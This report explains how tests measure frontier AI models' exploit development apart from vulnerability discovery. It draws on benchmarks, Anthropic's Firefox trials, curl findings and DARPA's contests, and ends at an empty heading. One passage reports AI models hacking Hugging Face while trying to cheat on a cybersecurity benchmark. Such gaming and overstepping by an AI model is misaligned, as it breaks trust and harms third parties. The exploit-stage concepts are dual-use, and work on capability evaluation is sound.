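# Measuring exploit development separately from vulnerability discovery in frontier AI models

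## Flaws, exploits and the stages of an attack

An exploit is a program, or an input such as a file or a web page, that uses a software flaw to give an attacker unauthorised power. Security researchers distinguish exploit development, the work of building one, from vulnerability discovery, the earlier work of finding the flaw. Both used to depend on scarce human experts. Frontier models, the most capable AI systems, now do much of both, and AI companies, universities and government institutes have built tests to measure how much. Some tests count crashing a program as success, while others require the model to take control of a simulated company network.

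Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence on Anthropic's Claude Mythos models, distinguishes vulnerability discovery from exploit development. Discovery means finding weaknesses in software, while exploit development means using a known weakness to make the software do something unauthorised. An attacker needs to do both, and for most purposes much more.

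### From a mistake to a break-in

An image viewer might open files that each contain a caption and, near the start, a number giving the caption's length. The viewer sets aside that much memory, then copies in the whole caption without checking that the number is right. Ordinary files cause no problem, but if the number is too small, the caption runs past the end of its space and overwrites whatever the program stores in the adjacent memory. Someone might find this flaw by reading the source code, or by feeding the viewer thousands of malformed files until one causes an error.

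The discoverer then makes a file with an overlong caption, opens it, and the viewer crashes. That file is a proof of concept, which shows that the flaw is real. It gives an attacker almost nothing, because it only makes an image viewer close. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, say that a proof of concept indicates that someone can reach or reproduce a bug, not that an attacker could do harm with it. Sources differ on whether a crash counts as an exploit. Epoch AI's explanation of exploit development includes inputs that merely crash a program, whereas Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, complain that existing tests treat a crash as a successful exploit and so hide the hard part. The stricter usage is more informative, so in the rest of this report a crash alone is only a proof of concept. Even so, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026),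 in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, count producing one among the hardest steps towards an exploit, because whoever can crash the program on demand has located the bug and understood what triggers it.

To get further, the attacker has to turn an accident into something controllable. Suppose a carefully made caption changes one chosen value in the neighbouring memory and leaves the rest intact, so the viewer keeps running but shows the attacker memory it should have kept private. Exploit writers call a limited power like this a primitive. Reading protected memory is one primitive, and writing to a chosen place in memory is another. Much of exploit writing consists of using weak primitives to gain stronger ones.

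Software makers know this, and they build protections into programs and operating systems to interrupt the process. Two of them come up constantly in the tests:

- Memory randomisation places a program's code and data at different addresses each time it starts. It prevents an attacker from predicting where anything is, as Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, explain. An attacker who can write to any address still has to learn which address is worth writing to.
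- A sandbox confines one part of a program to its own area of memory or to a short list of permitted actions. It prevents the takeover of that part from spreading to the rest of the program or the computer.

For the image viewer, randomisation means the attacker probably needs the memory-reading primitive to find out where things are before a memory-writing primitive is of much use. If the viewer handles captions inside a sandbox, the attacker also needs a way out of the sandbox, which the caption flaw may not provide.

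If the attacker does get through, they achieve arbitrary code execution, meaning that the viewer runs instructions of the attacker's choosing. Wang and colleagues made unauthorised code execution the goal of their whole benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them) because it is one of the most severe things that can happen to a system. But the attacker's code has only the rights that the viewer has. For the web browser component that Lee and Brumley used in their tests, Cheng and colleagues compare the top score to control over one entire browser tab, which is serious but still less than control over the computer.

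The finished exploit may also be unreliable. For example, it might depend on how the viewer has arranged its memory, so that it works one time in five and crashes the viewer the other four. This hardly matters in a laboratory, where the researcher can open the file again. A real attacker may have only one chance, and Cheng and colleagues note that stability is therefore often critical in the exploits that people buy and sell. Making the exploit work nearly every time, on machines the attacker has never seen, is a separate engineering task.

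An attacker with a perfectly reliable exploit still has to choose a company, get the image to an employee and have the employee open it. The attacker then controls one program on that employee's computer, while the payroll records may be on a server three machines away. To reach them, the attacker has to explore the network, find a password, sign in to another machine, gain higher rights there and repeat, with each step depending on the one before. The whole undertaking, from first access to final goal, is called a campaign. Xiao and colleagues note that their tests of exploit development leave out finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection, all of which take time and resources.

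Unlike the other stages, detection evasion, or staying unnoticed, has no fixed place in the order. Companies run software that monitors for unusual programs, logins and network traffic, and some employ people to read the alerts. Any step can set off an alarm, including a failed first attempt with the image file. An intruder who carries out every technical step correctly can still fail if someone notices and disconnects the machine.

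Defenders mapped this sequence long before language models were involved. The best-known map is the "kill chain" from the defence company Lockheed Martin, which *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) divides into reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. The paper calls it a chain because a break at any link stops the attack. It concludes that intruders gain nothing from a brand-new exploit if they reuse tools that defenders already recognise and have measures against, a point that bears directly on how to read AI test scores.

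### Zero-days and N-days

A flaw's value to an attacker depends partly on who else knows about it. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The *zero day attack* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines such an attack as one that exploits a "previously unknown hardware, firmware, or software vulnerability". An N-day is a flaw that the maker has already disclosed or patched, where N is the number of days since then.

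Xiao and colleagues argue that N-days are in some ways more dangerous than zero-days, because the patch shows where the flaw was. An attacker can compare the old version of the image viewer with the new one, see that the new one checks the caption length, and attack anyone who has not updated yet. The patch gap is the time between the release of a fix and its installation on people's machines. A short delay in updating used to be fairly safe. The WannaCry worm of 2017 struck 59 days after Microsoft released its fix, and in a 2020 analysis of 25 N-days by the security firm Mandiant, which Xiao and colleagues cite, 16 took attackers a month or longer to exploit. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released only to selected organisations in April 2026, wrote its first working exploit from a Firefox patch in just under an hour.

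Some cases do not fit neatly into either category. Irregular, a security lab that tests models for AI companies, describes a run in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol noticed a bug fix that programmers had added to a project's public source code 55 minutes before the test began. The fix did not reach users until four days later. Irregular calls this an "ε-day", after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity.

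N-days are also useful for building tests because a known flaw has a repaired version to compare against. A grader can run the model's file on both versions and give credit only if it crashes the unrepaired one and not the repaired one, which rules out credit for triggering some other bug. However, old flaws are public, so a model's training data may include descriptions of them.

### How a language model attacks anything

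A language model on its own produces text. Software called a scaffold makes it an agent, a system that acts over many steps, by giving it tools, memory and repeated turns. In a typical test, the scaffold sends the model a description of the task, and the model replies with a command, such as one to search the source code or start the target program. The scaffold runs the command on an isolated machine and returns the output, which the model uses to choose its next command. Lee and Brumley's scaffold offers six tools for setting up the task, running commands, listing, reading and writing files, and submitting an attempt for grading.

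A score therefore measures a model and its scaffold together. On one flaw in *ExploitBench*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got as far as controlling the program's flow when it ran in the researchers' own plain scaffold. When it ran in OpenAI's command-line tool, it achieved arbitrary code execution.

The other setting that can change a result even when the model stays the same is the budget, meaning the turns, time, tokens or money that the model may use in one attempt. (Tokens are the fragments of words in which models read and write.) There is no standard unit. Lee and Brumley allow 300 turns, where a turn is one round of the model's reasoning plus one use of a tool. Wang and colleagues allow two hours, and Xiao and colleagues allow three million tokens for each attempt on Firefox. Lee and Brumley object to time limits because a model whose provider has slow servers gets less done in the same time.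 They note that the number of turns models completed within the two hours of *ExploitGym* varied roughly eightfold. They also object to limits on money, because these penalise models whose makers charge more.

The size of the budget matters as well as its unit. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that models solved about 8% of its tasks only after it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. So failure on a small budget is weak evidence that a model cannot do a task, and a well-funded criminal group or state would not stop at the tester's limit.

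### Two kinds of test

Most of these tests are based on one of two exercises that security professionals already used to train people. In a capture-the-flag task, the organisers hide a secret string of characters, the flag, where a player can reach it only by defeating the target's defences. Players prove success by submitting the correct string, which makes grading easy. *ExploitGym* uses the same method, with each target creating a new flag that the model can reach only by executing unauthorised code. A second check is still necessary because the model may have reached the flag through a different, easier flaw than the one being tested.

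A cyber range is a simulated computer network of several machines running ordinary services, with weaknesses arranged so that one leads to the next. The agent has to find and follow the whole path. According to Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, the institute moved from adapting public capture-the-flag challenges to building its own ranges because the challenges were unrealistic, limited in complexity, and poor at representing the monitoring that real defenders do.

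Ranges can still have that last problem. In the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI acknowledges that its range had no defenders to notice and disrupt the model. The range also had less of the clutter that builds up in a network people use for work, which makes the right path easier to spot. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that tests include active defenders. Success on a range without them is good evidence that a model can chain steps together but little evidence that it can stay hidden.

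### "Weaponization", and four abilities to keep apart

News reports and technical papers often say that a model can "weaponize" a flaw, but the word has no settled meaning. Hutchins and colleagues use it for a packaging step, in which the attacker joins an existing exploit to a remote-control program and hides the pair in a file such as a PDF. Lee and Brumley use "exploit weaponization" for writing the exploit after triggering a bug, and Xiao and colleagues use "weaponizing a patch" in much the same sense. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study that keeps Lockheed Martin's stages, includes fake company profiles and ideas for a publicity campaign among the real cases of AI misuse it classifies as weaponization. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* (2026)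 reports that the model "discovers and weaponizes" flaws, and a reader could easily take "weaponizes" to cover everything after discovery, including a finished attack.

That ambiguity is expensive, because a model might be able to write the exploit for the image viewer and still be unable to get from the viewer to the payroll server. It is better to drop the word and name the ability. Besides vulnerability discovery, there are four:

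- *Exploit development*: turning the known caption flaw into a file that gives the attacker unauthorised power.
- *Reliability*: getting that result again and again, including on the first try against an unfamiliar machine.
- *Detection evasion*: reaching the goal without the people or tools that watch the network noticing.
- *Campaign execution*: carrying the attack through all its dependent steps, from first access to the payroll records.

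Not all testers divide an attack this way. OpenAI reviewed past cyber incidents that did severe harm and found three skills in every one: discovery of advanced exploits, automation of the attack from end to end, and consistency, which helps an attacker "scale damage and/or avoid discovery". The first skill combines finding a flaw with exploiting it, and the third combines reliability with evasion. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also groups vulnerability research with exploitation, but it scores evasion separately. The model scored 56% on evasion and 91% on vulnerability research and exploitation, a gap that a combined score would have hidden.

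Developers use such scores to decide how tightly to control a model, usually by comparing them with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which they have committed in advance to stronger safeguards. The decision also requires judgment. OpenAI called excellent results on all three of its tests "necessary but not sufficient" for its High rating in cybersecurity, but treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule the rating out. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a score of 100% on *ExploitBench* and warned that the model's exposure to old flaws may have inflated it. By then the company had tested the model on newer flaws and on a hardened browser and operating system. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it had also delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. It is therefore important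 to ask which of these abilities any such test measures, and what a developer should do when a model scores high.

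## Why finding a flaw and exploiting it need separate scores

The case for scoring discovery and exploit development separately is that they take different skills, models improve at them at different rates, and they shift the balance between attackers and defenders in different ways. If so, two very different models can get the same score for overall "cyber capability". Suppose one model finds 90% of the flaws in some software and can exploit 10% of them, while another finds 10% and can exploit 90%. Both complete 9% of attacks from start to finish. But if both are given a published patch, which shows where the flaw is, the second model succeeds about nine times as often.

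There is fairly good evidence that finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills. The evidence that models improve at them at different rates is weaker than much of the commentary on Claude Mythos suggests, mainly because hardly anyone has measured discovery on its own.

### Do the tasks need different skills?

*SWE-Test* (2026), a benchmark for vulnerability discovery alone, divides that ability into understanding code in depth, correcting mistakes from feedback, and exploring the paths a program can take. Writing an exploit requires all of these skills, but also building exploit primitives and getting past protections. Given this overlap, the practical question is whether a model that is good at one task is reliably good at the other.

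In early 2026, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 search the Firefox browser for two weeks. It found 22 vulnerabilities, of which Mozilla, Firefox's maker, rated 14 as high severity. Anthropic then gave the model the flaws it had reported and asked it to write exploits that could read and write a file on the target machine. Several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, produced two working exploits. Both worked only in a test environment without the browser's sandbox and some other protections. Anthropic concluded that the model was "much better at finding these bugs than it is at exploiting them". The comparison is rough, because nobody knows how many flaws the model missed or how many of those it found are exploitable, but two successes in several hundred attempts is a very low rate.

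Forescout, a security company, found the two abilities coming apart in both directions. In 2026 it gave eight models two short discovery tasks and two exploit tasks. All eight found both flaws. Four wrote a working exploit for the easier program, and only Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 managed the harder one. Three of the others understood the flaw in the easier program but got no further than crashing it. (The eighth, GPT-5.3-Codex, refused, so its failure says something about its safeguards and nothing about its ability.)

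Forescout's next, more realistic discovery task was to find a critical flaw in OpenNDS, which runs the sign-in pages of many Wi-Fi networks. Kimi K2.5, which had passed both exploit tasks, reported false flaws in all five runs. DeepSeek v3.2, which had failed the easier exploit task, found a real flaw in one of five runs. These samples are tiny, and that flaw was already public. Still, each model succeeded where the other failed, which would be odd if discovery and exploitation were a single ability.

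### Are models improving at different rates?

Forescout ran an earlier version of its test on 50 models in 2025, when 55% failed at discovery and 93% at exploit development. In 2026, none failed at discovery and 50% failed the easier exploit task. The two years are hard to compare because Forescout picked the 2026 models largely for their strong performance and ran them as agents with tools, whereas in 2025 a researcher carried out the models' instructions by hand. The figures show that both abilities improved, but not how fast, or whether exploit development is following discovery.

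Epoch AI made a more careful attempt in its June 2026 review of Claude Mythos Preview. It combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index, the Cyber-ECI, a version of its general Epoch Capabilities Index. The general method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty at the same time, assuming that a model's score rises along an S-shaped curve as its ability overtakes the difficulty. This allows comparison of models that have not all taken the same tests.

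*ExploitGym* estimates that only 60–70% of the flaws it includes allow arbitrary code execution, so Epoch AI's index treats 65% as a perfect score. Any ceiling of 50% or more would have given much the same result.

Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of a straight-line trend from early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), meaning that it scored what the trend predicted for a model released 7 months later. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Some commentators had said the two models were level. Epoch AI attributes part of the disagreement to some evaluators having tested an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5 but weaker than the version Anthropic gave its partners in April.

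Epoch AI interprets the result as a jump in exploit development, and says that its benchmarks "mostly" measure that. But besides tests that supply a flaw and ask for an exploit, the index includes capture-the-flag tasks, cyber ranges, a test of turning English into computer commands and a test of writing detection rules for defenders. Epoch AI attributes much of the jump to four sources. Two, *ExploitBench* and *ExploitGym*, supply the flaw. The other two are UK AISI's cyber ranges, which require a whole attack, and SCONE-bench, in which the model must both find and exploit flaws in smart contracts (programs that hold money on a blockchain). The 7 months are therefore best read as a lead in overall attack ability, with exploit development as a large part of it. In July, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was also far above the earlier trend,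 so the jump was not confined to one company.

There was no equivalent index for discovery. In June, Epoch AI could not identify a benchmark for finding flaws in source code on which the best models still had room to improve. The closest thing was an internal Anthropic test in which the model has to find a flaw itself and the lowest level of success is causing a crash. Claude Opus 4.8 caused a crash 61.5% of the time, Mythos Preview 76.7%, and its successor, Mythos 5, 80%. The improvement is clear, but there is no long-run trend to compare it with.

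#### The surge in reported flaws

Much of the public argument relied instead on the number of flaws that software makers disclosed. Epoch AI counted high- and critical-severity CVEs (entries in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities) from 21 large organisations. The monthly count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and 262% above the baseline in May. In a later Epoch AI count, the monthly total had reached about 2,500 by July, five times the highest month before the announcement.

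However, the number of flaws found depends on how hard people look as well as on how well the model searches, and both changed in April. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to the model and committed up to $100 million in usage credits, and OpenAI started its own programme. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had paid to run them on the same code. Showing a jump in discovery would require testing the old and new models on the same software with the same budget, not just counting disclosures.

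Sceptics' favourite counterexample was curl, a data-transfer tool installed on billions of devices. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes a Mythos scan of about 178,000 lines of code that reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, the curl team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false positives and one was an ordinary bug. Other AI tools had already led to 200–300 fixes in the previous 8–10 months, and Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos was meaningfully better than those tools, though he noted that this was only one codebase.

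Epoch AI took the result as a sign that earlier tools had already found whatever Mythos would have found. That looked reasonable in June, but curl still had many flaws left to find. On August 24 Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more and that OpenAI's Codex Security tool had no findings listed. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that within days another AI system found six flaws that received CVE numbers. Fort's company, Aisle, sells that system, but *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) also credits it with 35 published curl vulnerabilities over about a year. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that on November 5 an automated Anthropic service sent the project 45 more claimed vulnerabilities, 44 of them rated low severity in Anthropic's own analysis.

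The single flaw in May came from one scan, with one set-up and one amount of effort, so it does not show that Mythos was no better at discovery than earlier models. Nor is the surge in CVEs evidence that it was much better. Epoch AI guesses that the model's advantage in discovery lay mostly in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. The second premise is only half tested, because exploit development improved sharply in 2026 but nobody has shown whether discovery on a fixed budget kept pace. That uncertainty is a reason for separate scores, since a combined index makes it easy to assume that progress on one task applies to the other.

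### Who benefits from each ability?

Attackers and defenders can both use a model that finds flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability *p*. The attacker can then expect to find 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*) flaws that the defender has missed. That is 9 flaws when *p* is 0.1, 25 when it is 0.5, and 9 again when it is 0.9. In this simple example, better discovery helps attackers at first and defenders later, and if both sides find every flaw, the attacker has none that the defender doesn't know about.

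Defenders are probably somewhat better off than the formula implies. They can search new code for flaws before releasing it, and if attackers and defenders use the same AI model, they will find more of the same flaws than they would by chance. But each new generation of models may find subtler flaws that neither side could find before, which would restart the process.

The formula also leaves out the people who never install the fix. Many routers and industrial controllers rarely receive updates. For their owners the patch gap may never close, so a defender's discovery can leave them worse off. Exploit development mostly helps the attacker here, because a defender can repair a flaw without writing an exploit, while an attacker needs one to do anything. Xiao and colleagues attribute a large share of real-world harm to N-days. SecurityWeek reports that in their tests, Mythos Preview produced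 16 working exploits for Firefox and Windows within hours, and that Anthropic's public models also produced some with their safeguards off. A model like that could be dangerous even if it never discovered a flaw, because it could exploit the flaws that defenders discover.

Early data loosely fit this picture. The security firm VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only about 1% of AI-discovered flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. The firm's analysis suggests that, for now, frontier models are more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. The median time between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Both figures are weak evidence, because recent flaws have had little time to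 attract attackers, some attacks go unnoticed, and attackers may have sped up for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Locating the failure

A test can separate the two abilities by changing what it gives the model. Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentXploit*, did this with AgentXploit-Bench, a set of 72 publicly reported flaws in 12 open-source projects for building AI agents. The benchmark has three modes:

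- *Analysis only*: the model reads the source code but cannot run the program. It has to identify where an attacker's input enters and which sensitive operation that input can reach.
- *Exploit only*: the model receives a correct description of the flaw and has to make an attack work against a running copy.
- *End to end*: the model gets the code and the running copy without the description, and has to do both jobs.

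Human reviewers grade the analysis answers. In the other two modes, a separate program checks whether the harm occurred, so the score doesn't depend on the model's own report of success.

An end-to-end score alone does not show whether a system would gain more from better discovery or better exploitation. The researchers' own system uses one agent to search for flaws and another to attack them. Over three runs it averaged 71.8% on analysis, 88.0% on exploitation and 59.3% end to end. In the first run it failed end to end on 29 flaws. The searching agent never reported the right flaw in 20 of these cases. In the other 9 it did, but the attacking agent could not make the attack work. The attacking agent succeeded on 43 of the 52 flaws passed to it, or 83%. Perfect exploitation would have raised that run's end-to-end result from 60% to 72%, while perfect discovery with the same exploitation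 rate would have raised it to about 83%.

Liang and colleagues assign each failure to the earliest stage that went wrong, but the attacking agent might also have failed to exploit some of the 20 missed flaws. The exploit-only mode is a useful check because it tests exploitation on every flaw, whether or not the searching agent found it.

Discovery was the main obstacle here, the reverse of what Anthropic saw with Opus 4.6 on Firefox. The kind of flaw probably explains the difference. Once someone understands that a program will open any file a stranger names, exploiting it takes little more work, whereas a memory flaw in a browser may take days of work after someone finds it. Neither task is harder in general, so a developer cannot estimate one score by applying a fixed ratio to the other. The exact percentages will not carry over to other settings, because Liang and colleagues used one family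 of models and 22 of their 72 flaws came from a single project.

A recovery score can hide false alarms. Of the five flaws that the searching agent reported for one project, two were valid and within the benchmark's scope, one was a real problem outside it, and two were wrong. Someone has to spend time rejecting the wrong ones, so a discovery score needs a false-positive rate beside it.

### Objections

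One objection is that discovery cannot be separated from exploitation even in principle, because a working exploit is the best proof that a flaw is real. A model can only guess at flaws until it attacks the program, which lets it discard its bad guesses. There is good evidence for this. Epoch AI attributes Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms partly to its skill with exploits. Two Glasswing partners, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, noted that the model could chain minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped them choose what to fix first. If discovery means finding flaws that matter, it includes some exploit skill.

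Most checking, however, takes much less than a full exploit. When Forescout used an AI framework to scan a newer version of OpenNDS, the framework produced 72 alerts and discarded 66 itself. A second agent then ran proof-of-concept scripts for the remaining six against a running copy and confirmed only two. Mozilla also valued the small test cases and detailed proofs of concept in Anthropic's reports. Testers can therefore let a model verify its findings by triggering the flaw, and separately score whether it can use the flaw to gain unauthorised power. The two scores will still be correlated, and training a model to be better at one task may well improve the other.

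Another objection is that agents do not always use the flaw they are given. Nearly a third of Mythos Preview's successful attacks in *ExploitGym* went through a different one, so supplying a flaw does not remove discovery from the test. Liang and colleagues deal with this by giving credit only when the flaw the system reported matches the flaw it exploited, and by listing other real findings separately (there were eight). That rule is right for working out which skill a model used but wrong for estimating danger, because a successful attack harms the victim whichever flaw it uses. It is therefore sensible to report both counts.

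The hardest objection to answer is that real attackers need the whole chain, so only whole attacks are worth measuring. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Epoch AI reports that the attack used at least three previously unknown flaws across the two companies' systems. Nobody gave the models a flaw or divided the work into stages. Multiplying stage scores also can't replace testing a whole attack. On AgentXploit-Bench, the stage scores of 88.0% and 71.8% multiply to 63%, slightly more than the 59.3% that the system achieved on the whole task, and such gaps could add up over a long campaign.

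This is a good reason to run end-to-end tests, and Liang and colleagues make theirs the primary result, but it is a poor reason to run only those tests. An attacker who starts with a patch, a purchased exploit or a skilled human partner needs the model for only part of the work. A model that fails an end-to-end test because it cannot find flaws may still be very useful to that attacker.

Testers separate discovery from exploit development by controlling what they give the model and what they award credit for. They can then locate a failure and see which ability a new model has gained. Separate scores cannot establish that the two abilities are independent inside the model, and a low score on one does not make a high score on the other safe. The two percentages should not be compared directly, because 70% on a discovery task and 70% on an exploit task do not represent equal skill. It is more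 informative to compare models given the same flaws and the same budget, and to report discovery, exploit development and end-to-end results side by side.

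## What DARPA's contests and the early benchmarks counted as success

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, has run two contests for systems that find and fix software flaws automatically. Both asked entrants for a "proof of vulnerability" but defined it differently. In the 2016 final of the Cyber Grand Challenge, entrants had to take partial control of a program or leak its secret memory. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, they only had to crash the program. The earlier contest, which predates modern language models, therefore set a higher bar for attackers, and the numbers of flaws "proved" in the two contests are not comparable. The first benchmarks for language models differ from one another just as much in what they count as success.

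### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014) state the contest's aim as a new generation of "autonomous cyber defense capabilities", and they ban human assistance during the events. Each system received programs written for the contest, all with at least one planted flaw. It had to supply repaired versions that still worked, and it could also prove that the originals were vulnerable.

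The qualifying round accepted a crash as proof. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, the organisers' account of the scoring, explain that systems had 24 hours to work on 131 programs. In the final, seven systems attacked each other's running copies over 96 rounds, and an ordinary crash no longer counted. DARPA's *Understanding Proofs of Vulnerability in CFE* sets out two kinds of proof for the final:

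- *Type 1, a controlled crash.* The program had to crash with two values that the attacker had agreed in advance with the contest's software. One had to be in the instruction pointer, which holds the address of the next instruction, and the other in another of the processor's registers. The organisers used this as a stand-in for running the attacker's own code.
- *Type 2, a memory disclosure.* The attacker had to report four consecutive bytes from a page of 4,096 random bytes in the program's memory. This was a stand-in for stealing a secret.

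Both types of proof are primitives, so they prove more than a crash but less than arbitrary code execution. A Type 1 proof shows that an attacker can redirect the program, but not that they can make it do anything useful afterwards. A Type 2 proof was easier than its real-world equivalent in one respect, because attackers didn't have to find the secret page. According to DARPA's *Submitting a Challenge Binary*, the page was at the same known address in every program, whereas memory randomisation would normally force attackers to search for it.

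The secret was also short, at four bytes. One team's system sometimes sent random guesses, and Price and colleagues report that one was right. Four bytes can take about 4.3 billion values, but a match at any of roughly 4,000 positions on the page counted, so each guess had about a one-in-a-million chance.

#### One score for attack, repair and service

DARPA multiplied three numbers to get a team's score for each service in each round of the final:

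score = availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 1, and fell if the team's version of the program lost functions or used too much time or memory. Security was 2 if no rival's attack succeeded and 1 if any did. Evaluation was 1 plus the share of the six rivals that the team had successfully attacked. The three scores were multiplied, so a team that had full availability, blocked every attack and successfully attacked all six rivals earned 1 × 2 × 2 = 4.

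This formula made the total a poor guide to exploit ability. A team that proved its attack against three of its six rivals earned 1 × 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 if one rival also successfully attacked it, while a team that did nothing earned 2 if no rival successfully attacked it.

Patching also had drawbacks. Installing a new version took the service offline for a round, so the team scored zero for that round, and rivals could download the new version and search it for flaws. Competitors proved only 20 of the 82 sets of programs vulnerable, so many patches protected against attacks that never came. Price and colleagues conclude that teams would have scored better by waiting for a successful attack before patching.

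The final's closest equivalent to an exploit score was 20 out of 82, which is hard to interpret. For the other 62, the systems may have missed the flaws, or they may have found them and failed to gain the control that a proof required. DARPA knew that these were different problems and asked each program's developer to rate every flaw as easy, medium or hard, with separate ratings for discovering, proving and fixing it. In MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *CROMU 00097*, an archived contest program, the developer rated one flaw easy to discover but medium to prove. These ratings were subjective, and the official score did not use the distinction.

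### The AI Cyber Challenge

The second contest moved from made-up programs to real open-source software written in C and Java, and gave entrants access to commercial language models. An early scoring proposal, DARPA's *Request for Comments Scoring and Exemplar Preview* (2023), cites an estimate that critical flaws took 205 days to fix on average. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the contest that some of its organisers co-wrote, describes a final in which seven systems ran unaided for about 143 hours, each with $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credits.

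DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defines a vulnerability as "one which enables a harness-reachable crash", where a harness is a small program that feeds an input to one part of the software under test. A proof of vulnerability was an input that reliably reproduced the crash, which is a proof of concept in this report's terms. Competitors earned at most 2 points for each one.

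A patch earned up to 6 points. The patched software had to build and pass tests of its normal functions, and the patch had to stop every known crash from that flaw, including those that rival teams and the organisers had produced. Teams could also earn points for judging whether a bug report was correct and for matching each proof to the right patch. A system that immediately submitted a proof and a working patch, and linked the two, earned 2 points for the proof, 6 for the patch and 4 for the link. The total of 12 was six times what the proof earned alone.

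DARPA also multiplied each challenge's total by 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of submissions that were accurate. This penalty grows slowly at first, so a system that was wrong half the time lost only about 6%. But Theori, one of the finalists, lost 16.3 points to inaccuracy and finished third, less than 9 points behind Trail of Bits.

#### The results

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43. It gives the patching rate as 68% of the flaws identified, but 43 is 68% of all 63 planted flaws and 80% of the 54 found. Some accounts give lower percentages because DARPA at first announced 70 planted flaws.

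The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 in August 2025, and Zhang, Park and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems had patched 12. The search continued after the final, with prizes for work on important software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities by March 2026.

The most quoted figure is a cost of about $152 per task. The award slides by the programme's manager, Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, show that a "task" was any successful submission, whether a proof, a patch, a judgment on a bug report or a link between them, so $152 is not the cost of finding or fixing a flaw. Total spending was $359,000, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws, planted and real, in DARPA's original count. This is only a rough guide, because seven teams were duplicating one another's work.

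It is also unclear how much of the crash-finding needed AI. Zhang, Park and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer, a tool that tries many varied inputs, on the harnesses known to reach planted flaws. The fuzzer found 34 of the 63 flaws. The contest systems found 22 that it could not, many of which required inputs in a complicated format or an understanding of a recent code change. Language models were probably the main reason the systems found those 22, but a crash by itself is not evidence of sophisticated reasoning.

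A patch could also pass every automatic check and still be wrong. The same researchers gave two AI coding agents the planted flaws and had people review the patches that passed. The reviewers judged 38% of one agent's passing patches and 46% of the other's to be wrong. Some suppressed the crash without repairing its cause, and others changed what the software did. Most finalists had lower error rates than the two agents, but two had much higher ones.

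### Why defenders did not need full exploits

DARPA designed the scoring to reward systems useful to open-source maintainers, who usually need only a reproducible crash to work on a repair. Knowing whether an attacker could have gained control might affect how urgently they act but rarely changes the repair.

Under these rules, a team would have lost points by developing an exploit. A full exploit earned no more than a crash, and a proof lost value over time, falling to half by the deadline. A system that spent a day turning a crash into an exploit would have done better to look for the next flaw.

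Both contests had a defensive purpose, so that purpose doesn't fully explain the choice. Finalists in the Cyber Grand Challenge defended live services against each other, so DARPA needed successful attacks to measure the defences. The AI Cyber Challenge measured them with known crashes and function tests instead. The older kind of proof would also have been hard to reuse. DARPA could put a secret page into every program in the Cyber Grand Challenge because it controlled the operating system and commissioned the programs, but the AI Cyber Challenge used 24 existing projects. Control of the instruction pointer is also a poor measure for the 23 planted flaws in Java, which normally prevents programs from corrupting memory in that way.

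These criteria were reasonable for a contest about repairing software, but the contest's results are a poor measure of attack ability.

### The early benchmarks for language models

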